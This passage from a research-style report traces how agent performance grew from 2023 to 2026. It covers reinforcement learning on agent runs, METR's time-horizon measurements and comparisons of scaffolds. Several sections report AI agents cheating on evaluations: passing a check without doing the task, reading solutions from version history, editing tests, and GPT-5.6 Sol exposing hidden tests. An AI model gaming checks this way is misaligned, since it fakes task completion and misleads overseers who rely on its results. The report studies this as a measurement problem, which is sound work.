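The scaffold comparison, by contrast, understates the gain, because METR measured its eight points from the basic loop, which was already better than AutoGPT. Somebody who switched from AutoGPT in 2023 to METR's best scaffold would have gained more than eight points without changing models. Some of that gain would have come from removing parts of AutoGPT's scaffold. METR's figures therefore overstate how much of what AutoGPT lacked was post-training and understate how much was scaffolding.

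The choice of tasks affects both figures. METR picked tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for current agents. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. This selection spreads out the scores of agents in that range, so a more varied set would probably show smaller differences. Science questions and numerical estimates also make up 35% of the score, and a better file editor helps little with either.

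This may explain why SWE-agent's interface seemed to help more than METR's extra tools. SWE-agent solved 64% more tasks than an agent using the plain command line, while METR's best scaffold solved about 27% more than its basic one. Every SWE-bench task requires finding and editing a few lines in a large codebase, so one good editing command can help with all of them, whereas a scaffold for many kinds of work has no single bottleneck to remove. The comparison is loose, since the models differed and METR's true gain could be anywhere from zero to twice the measured gain.

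METR thought that outsiders would find it hard to dramatically improve a model with competent post-training, but it called the evidence inconclusive and expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It hadn't tried some obvious methods, such as using human demonstrations to train the model that proposes actions. It could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. METR thought a developer with full access to the weights might get considerably stronger results.

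## Training models to act, 2024 to 2026

METR could train GPT-4 only to imitate examples. Between 2024 and 2026, developers began training models with reinforcement learning on whole agent runs of dozens of steps, so the models learned from the outcomes of their own actions.

### From GPT-4o to checkable rewards

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before this change. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of whether an agent could copy itself and obtain resources. One task was to load an open language model on a rented cloud account and make it available over the web, much like a task that every agent had failed in Kinniment and colleagues' study. GPT-4o had the relevant tools but scored 0% over 100 trials.

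Most runs completed some of the steps, such as creating a login key, but the model often spent a long time debugging simple mistakes by trial and error. A few runs passed the automated check without doing the task. In one, the model set up a web server of the right form but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. METR also ran GPT-4o in a simple agent on 86 other tasks and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4.

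Until 2025, according to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), developers mostly built models in three stages: pretraining on text, fine-tuning on instructions, and reinforcement learning from human ratings. That year they added a fourth major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of adding up all prime numbers below 20, where the model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77.

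Willison dates the start of this wave to September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first training it on worked examples, and the model still developed long chains of reasoning.

Developers soon trained models to use tools. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent built on a model trained with reinforcement learning to control a web browser through screenshots, clicks and typing. In February, OpenAI released a deep-research agent that used a version of its o3 model trained on tasks requiring a browser and Python code. By December, DeepSeek's V3.2 combined reasoning and tool use in a single model.

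Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained on checkable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. He thought earlier methods could hardly have produced these strategies, because nobody knows how a language model can best recover from a mistake. BabyAGI's developer had written one such strategy, the task list, into the program by hand.

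### How reinforcement learning on agent runs works

Suppose the task is to fix a software bug, and a set of tests can check the fix. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current model works on the bug several times in the same scaffold, each time with a fresh copy of the code. It picks its tokens partly by chance, so the runs differ.
2. A program runs the tests after each attempt. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
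3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each run. The result is the run's "advantage".
4. It then changes the weights so that the actions in above-average runs become more likely and those in below-average runs become less likely.

The updated model then goes on to other tasks. The fourth step follows a formula called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\,(R_i-\bar R)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$$

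The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ is the full set of the model's weights, and $J$ is the reward it earns on average, which here is its success rate.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest.
- $G$ is the number of runs in the group, $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $\bar R$ is the group's average reward.
- $T_i$ is the number of steps in run $i$.
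- $a_{i,t}$ is the action the model took at step $t$ of that run, and $c_{i,t}$ is the context it had at that point, as in the description of ReAct.
- $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model gives to that action in that context.

If two of eight runs pass the tests, the average reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. The advantages are

$$1 - 0.25 = +0.75 \quad\text{for a success and}\quad 0 - 0.25 = -0.25 \quad\text{for a failure.}$$

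The update therefore raises the probability of every action in the two successful runs and lowers, a third as strongly, the probability of every action in the six failed runs.

Real training programs add refinements. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 in the example and turns the two values into +1.73 and −0.58. They also limit how far one update can move a probability. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the basic idea to work from the 1990s, including a 1999 paper by Sutton and others.

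If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

This is 90% for a task the model solves a quarter of the time, but only 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. So the method needs tasks the model can already do sometimes.

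In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of training tasks matters. They had a model attempt each task in a large pool of software tasks four times. It failed every attempt on 73% of the tasks and solved 13% every time. An agent trained on 951 tasks that this model had solved one to three times improved, while training on 951 tasks picked at random from the pool produced no improvement.

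The check also has to be hard to cheat. Before adding safeguards, Du, Jiang and colleagues found agents reading the solution in the code's version history, downloading the official fix, and editing the tests. A training program that rewarded such runs would make cheating more likely. It would also have rewarded GPT-4o's web server, which passed the automated check.

### Repetition and recovery

AutoGPT's prompt included instructions to use as few steps as possible and to keep reviewing past actions, but the model often didn't follow them. Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to limit its steps and review its actions.

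Suppose that in one of the six failed runs the model issues the same search 30 times, until it reaches the step limit. Each search has an advantage of −0.25, and from the second one on, the context already contains the search and its result. The update therefore makes the model less likely to repeat a search it has already done. Now suppose that in one of the successful runs the model's first edit breaks a test, and the model reads the error message and corrects the edit. The correction has an advantage of +0.75, so the model becomes more likely to recover from an error, and nobody has to define repetition or recovery for either change to happen.

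The faulty first edit also gets +0.75, because the formula gives one score to the whole run. Golubev and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge. Faulty edits should be more common in failed runs than in successful ones, so the misplaced credit should average out, but only over very many runs.

Details of the training set-up can also undo the benefit. Many developers discard runs that exceed the context window, to keep noise out of the rewards. Golubev and colleagues found that these were often the runs in which the agent was stuck in a loop. If the training program discards them, it never penalizes looping, and loops can become more frequent. They kept such runs and subtracted a penalty from the reward of long ones:

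$$\frac{\text{steps taken} - \text{threshold}}{\text{step limit} - \text{threshold}}$$

With a threshold of 60 steps and a limit of 80, for example, a run of 70 steps would lose half a point.

Results from trained agents are mixed. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web. After the model had learned to imitate a stronger agent, its most common failure was still repeating the same search or reopening the same page. Reinforcement learning then cut the share of runs that hit the length limit from about 28% to 2%. *PaperGuide* (2026) likewise reports that repeated actions declined steadily while its agent was learning to read papers.

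But as the runs of Du, Jiang and colleagues' coding agent became longer during training, the share of test tasks on which it used up its budget in a repetitive pattern rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The agent did learn to check its work. It reread a file after changing it in 74% of runs at the start of training and in 98% by the end. It improved much less at recovering from failed commands. Among runs in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

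*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared training the model with changing the scaffold as ways to reduce repetition. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, on tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. The scaffold summarized the history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens, so the agent had about as little context to work with as AutoGPT did with GPT-4.

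| Change | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Scaffold: fetch relevant past steps from a memory | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Scaffold: block exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Scaffold: have the model reflect when it is stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Scaffold: keep the full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Training: reinforcement learning with a penalty for loops | 15.0% | 24.7% |
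| Training: prefer the action that broke the loop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

The method in the last row uses runs in which the agent got into a loop and later got out. It pairs the repeated action with the first later action that did not repeat an earlier step, and trains the model to prefer the later action in the original context. This is not reinforcement learning on outcomes, because it never uses the result of the task.

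When repeated calls were blocked, the model still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block. After the preference training, it did so in 14%.

Forgetting accounts for some of the loops, but not all. Chen, Singh and colleagues took 300 histories and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. But even with its full history, the model looped in 29% of whole runs. This fits Corin's runs with AutoGPT, in which the model repeated a plan it had just written.

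Training the 8-billion-weight model to stop repeating itself hardly raised its success rate. It took about five steps per task instead of 15, so it mostly failed sooner. The same kind of training raised the success rates of two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, by about seven points each. A model may often repeat itself because it can't find a better action, and after it stops, it still has to be able to do something useful instead.

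### The same scaffold with new weights

Several teams have kept the scaffold and test tasks fixed, trained only the model, and measured the difference. Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model from 2024 with 72 billion weights, and ran it in a loop modelled on SWE-agent. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for fairness.

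At first the model solved 11.4%, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. The team had it attempt about 7,200 separate training tasks ten times each, collected 6,548 successful runs, and trained the model to imitate them, leaving out the steps with format errors. This raised the score to 20.5%. A first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.7%, and a second stage to 39.0%.

The rise from 20.5% to 35.7% is the clearest evidence for reinforcement learning, because both scores come from the same context length. For the second stage, the team doubled the context window and the step limit and chose harder tasks, so the last three points of improvement don't come from changes to the model's weights alone.

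Some of the improvement came from greater reliability. Before any training, the model solved 31% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, so it could already do many of the tasks that it usually failed. After training, it solved 58.4% at least once in ten attempts, so it also solved tasks that it had previously failed all ten times.

Other teams had very different results with similar methods. Golubev and colleagues list DeepSWE, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 42.2%, and SkyRL-Agent, which raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 18.0% to only 21.6%.

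Du, Jiang and colleagues started from a much stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from February 2026. They trained it separately in three unmodified coding scaffolds: OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode. The agents attempted each training task eight times. None of the training tasks came from the codebases in the test.

Qu and colleagues put a model with only 4 billion weights in a plain ReAct loop with two tools, one to search and one to open a page. They first trained it to imitate Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent built on a model with 30 billion weights. They then used reinforcement learning in a copy of part of the web with 32 million pages, where the agent made 73 million tool calls. They tested the agent on GAIA's text-only questions.

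| Team and scaffold | Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-agent style | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Du, Jiang and colleagues, OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | – | 70.4% |
| Du, Jiang and colleagues, Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | – | 68.2% |
| Du, Jiang and colleagues, OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 57.2% | – | 66.6% |
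| Qu and colleagues, ReAct | GAIA, text only | 28.2% | 55.6% | 71.3% |

The gains Du, Jiang and colleagues report are probably a little too high, because they use the best score from each training run. In OpenHands, the best score was 70.4%, but the agent scored 68.6% at the last of 26 evaluations. They also trained only once per scaffold, so it isn't clear how much the gains would vary between runs.

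In the GAIA experiment, most of the small model's improvement came from imitating a teacher model that scored 70.9%, so some of what it learned depended on another team's extensive training. After imitation, the small model scored 15 points below its teacher. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to match the teacher's.

A model can also learn habits that suit only one scaffold. Du, Jiang and colleagues tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team had post-trained from a slightly newer Qwen model. It scored 3.4 points higher than that Qwen model in Claude Code and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. So training doesn't always remove the need to fit the model and the scaffold to each other.

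### What else changed after 2023

AutoGPT scored about 5% on GAIA with GPT-4. Qu and colleagues' model, which has only 4 billion weights, scored 28% before they had trained it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Qu and colleagues used only the text questions and much better search tools. Even so, a model that small probably couldn't have done this in 2023. Their own training can't explain the score, so models had improved in other ways too.

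GPT-4o could read 16 times as much text as the original GPT-4, had a built-in format for calling tools, and cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo. It still scored 0% on OpenAI's autonomy tasks, so these three changes were not enough by themselves.

They may still have been necessary. In the OpenHands experiment, the agent's average run grew during training from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens and from 47 to 83 steps. The longer runs averaged 11 times the length of GPT-4's original context window. Training also took about 65,000 runs, since the agent went through 2,699 tasks three times, attempting each task eight times per pass. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, that would have been extremely expensive.

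Chen, Singh and colleagues compared context and training directly. They trained a second version of the 8-billion-weight model on loops from several kinds of task, and tested it with a summarized history and with a full one.

| | Summarized history | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: tasks solved | 25.1% | 31.7% |
| Trained model: tasks solved | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Original model: runs with a loop | 57.3% | 29.0% |
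| Trained model: runs with a loop | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The full history added 6.6 points to the success rate, the training added 5.2, and both together added 11.1, close to their sum. But after training, the amount of history the agent could see no longer affected looping.

**Pretraining.** Du, Jiang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the next model in the series, released two months after the one they trained. It scored 3.4 points higher than its predecessor in OpenHands, 1.0 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Their own reinforcement learning raised the older model's scores by 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points. But two months of progress is small compared with the change between 2023 and 2025, and Alibaba may have changed the post-training as well as the pretraining.

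It's hard to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning in commercial models, because outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. In pretraining, the models saw problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable, but they solved no new ones, even with 128 attempts at each. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models knew, they learned to solve harder problems. When the training problems were far beyond their range, the gains disappeared.

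In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining problems used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve longer problems in that setting when it made up 1% of the data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. These were tiny models doing sums, not agents, but the result matches the calculation about groups of eight runs, because reinforcement learning has to start from something the model occasionally gets right.

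Larger models seem to behave in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen but failed completely on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers continue next-token prediction on selected text, often mathematics and code. Qwen's mid-training data contained a lot of worked reasoning, so the model sometimes corrected itself even before reinforcement learning.

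Mid-training can also prepare a model for tool use. *MidTool* (2026) compares models with and without it. Both ended reinforcement learning with similar rewards on the training tasks, but the mid-trained models did clearly better on other tests of tool use. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the two stages as complementary: mid-training can supply missing skills, and reinforcement learning can combine and strengthen them.

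Comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning can therefore overstate its contribution. A jump from 20% to 36% shows what reinforcement learning added to one model, but the same training might have added very little to a weaker base model. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, this kind of training became viable only with base models from about 2024. GPT-4's base model was older. But agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo completed some of METR's tasks and some of SWE-bench, so there were some successes to reinforce. The cleanest test would be to apply 2025 methods to the 2023 GPT-4 base model, but OpenAI has never released its weights.

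## Changing the model or the scaffold while the other stays fixed, 2025 to 2026

Researchers outside OpenAI can't retrain GPT-4, but they can pay to run old and new commercial models in much the same loop, on the same tasks, and see how much further the new ones get. They can also move one recent model from a simple loop into an elaborate commercial scaffold. METR has done both, and its results suggest that the model matters far more than the scaffold. Other researchers measured agents' cost as well as their success rate, and found that the scaffold had large effects.

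### How METR measures a time horizon

METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with the organization's latest estimates, describes the procedure:

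1. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the results.
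3. METR checks the runs for cheating, and normally counts a run that cheated as a failure.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length.

If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the agent's time horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

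In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 42 minutes. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so these two numbers give the slope:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(320/42)} \approx \frac{1.39}{2.93} \approx 0.47.$$

With that slope, the model should complete about 76% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 16-hour tasks.

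Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every five-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

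The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each one is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success. METR times people who have never seen the project before, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their time horizons differ greatly between fields.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6

METR (2026) published revised estimates in January, based on 228 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

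| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
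| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, after the January estimates, so the last row isn't perfectly comparable with the others. Even so, Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 90 times that of the GPT-4 model AutoGPT's first users had. METR found that time horizons doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023.

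Most of this growth came after GPT-4o. In the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the estimate rose from 3.5 minutes to 5, a difference well within the margins of error. The original GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes with a 32,000-token window, and the November 2023 version scored 3.6 with a 128,000-token window, so a larger window by itself seems to have added nothing. The time horizon then grew 24-fold in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. Developers began to train models on checkable rewards during those months, so the timing fits the explanation that training taught models to act, though developers were changing other things as well.

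The scale exaggerates part of this leap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, using results from 26 models. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can move a model's time horizon through that range quickly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were at the low end of this range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it. The later growth, from one hour to five or twelve, is harder to attribute to the scale.

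The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check couldn't rule out that METR had assigned better people to the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

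### Did the scaffold stay the same?

METR didn't run every model in the same scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of the earlier models in modular-public, part of a family of scaffolds that METR describes as very similar to ReAct. With newer models, METR first tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. It used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, for GPT-5.

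Around the end of 2025, METR moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. The move changed some details of the scaffold and its prompts. METR ran five models in both systems on the older set of tasks, which gives some evidence of how much such changes matter.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
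| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that the scaffold affected them somewhat. The largest difference, GPT-4o's, was a factor of about 1.5, while GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 differed by a factor of 90. For each of the three models that METR ran in both systems on the newer tasks, the two time horizons were almost identical.

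Newer models also had larger token budgets. METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 up to 16 million, whereas its March 2024 study had allowed 500,000. The smaller budget probably didn't hold GPT-4 back much, because its scores in that study had stopped rising before the limit. The ability to use millions of tokens is itself a capability that newer models have and GPT-4 mostly lacked.

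So a model from late 2025, in a loop whose basic design dates from 2022, can complete many tasks that take an expert several hours. This is strong evidence that $P(m_1, s_0)$ is high. But it doesn't quite test AutoGPT's own scaffold, because METR's loop gives the model a working command line and reliable tool calls, while AutoGPT made the model write its own JSON and retrieved its memories from a vector store. In 2024, METR found that GPT-4 did worse in AutoGPT than in a plain loop with Bash and Python, and the same might be true of a newer model.

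Programming benchmarks show a similar pattern. With mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down successor to SWE-agent that gives the model only a Bash tool, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) solved roughly 67% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against about 74% in a fuller scaffold. A year earlier, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite with all of SWE-agent's special commands, and 11% with an ordinary command line. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the newer model did far better without the special commands than the older one did with them, and the fuller scaffold added about seven points in both cases.

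### When agents cheat and the tasks run out

By 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, few of which were long enough to be hard for them. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon extends to 66 hours.

A hypothetical example shows why the estimates become so unstable. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. The logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 50 hours. If the agent instead completes 65% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve is flatter and doesn't reach 50% until about 150 hours. A difference of five percentage points on the longest tasks triples the time horizon, and with so few long tasks, a handful of runs could easily make that difference.

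METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In some runs, Sol submitted intermediate answers with hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

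| How METR treated the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Leaving these runs out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best models of the time in software and research work. The standard figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

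Counting cheating runs as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have completed some of those tasks honestly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Sol's cheating also makes it harder to separate the model's effect on scores from the scaffold's. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds that help a model equally could therefore get different scores because one discourages cheating more.

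On November 20, 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The updated suite includes much longer tasks, and the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is nearly 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed. The same models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no easily checked answer.

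### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

Many readers of these results objected that METR's scaffolds might be holding the models back, since they were plainer than Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into. In February 2026, METR tested this with two models, running each on the same tasks in both METR's scaffold and the one made by the model's developer.

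ReAct is the plain loop of one action at a time. The other three scaffolds work like this:

- **Triframe** adds several calls to the model before each action. One call produces advice on strategy, several others propose actions, and a further set rates the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the one with the highest rating.
- **Codex** is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.
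- **Claude Code** is also a loop, but the main agent can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps.

Codex and Claude Code have much longer prompts than ReAct and Triframe, with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their developers have also tuned them for their own models, while METR built its two scaffolds for general use.

METR used bootstrap sampling to compare two scaffolds. This method draws a new set of results at random from the real ones many times, so that some results appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both time horizons for each set. If one scaffold is clearly better, it should have the longer time horizon in nearly all of the samples.

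| Model | Developer's scaffold | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% of samples |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% of samples |

For Opus 4.5, the result was almost an exact tie. For GPT-5, Codex was probably a little worse than Triframe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR looked for technical reasons why the commercial scaffolds might have done badly. In some cases, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those answers. METR also suspected that Claude Code needed more than the 8 million tokens it had been given. A second run with 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

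Some of the remaining failures came from features that suit other kinds of work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and concluded only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway, and METR suspects that the model avoided unchecking items it had already ticked off. On another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs it used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results.

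People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and correcting it as they go. A scaffold that makes this easier can be very useful to a programmer without raising the score of an agent that works alone. METR's comparison measures only how well agents work alone, but that is what AutoGPT was supposed to do.

The failure to find a difference also doesn't prove that none exists, since confidence intervals as wide as Opus 4.5's could hide a moderate advantage. METR thought that better prompts, such as ones that encouraged the agent not to give up early, might help the commercial scaffolds somewhat. However, its earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also showed no major improvement.

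Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Even among METR's own scaffolds, the best choice seems to depend on the model.

### The evidence for scaffolds

The best data for the opposing case come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project to test many models in several scaffolds under the same conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about \$40,000 in total. Previously, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

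HAL records the cost of every run as well as whether it succeeded. In September 2025, a million tokens of input cost \$15 with Claude Opus 4.1, 150 times the \$0.10 charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paying more didn't reliably improve results. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. In most of the comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer made it less accurate.

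In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a later version of these data, covering 18 models, to study how much the scaffold matters. HAL usually runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in a specialist one associated with the benchmark. In the general-purpose scaffold, the model takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, moving a model from this scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to about two years of progress.

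They then compared the overall influence of scaffolds and models. They converted each accuracy score $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 94% to 95% raises this number by 0.19, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by only 0.04. They first predicted the result from the cost and the benchmark alone:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{cost}) + \gamma_{\text{benchmark}} + \text{error}.$$

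This accounted for about 52% of the variation. Gundlach and colleagues then added either a separate term for each model or a separate term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the prediction more, so they concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

Scaffolds also changed which models came out on top. On GAIA, they compared the general-purpose scaffold with Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, a specialist scaffold for web research. Some models became cheaper and more accurate in the specialist scaffold, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. The result was 0.17, so the chance that any two models kept their order was

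$$\frac{1 + 0.17}{2} \approx 58\%,$$

hardly better than a coin flip. On most of the other benchmarks the rankings agreed moderately well.

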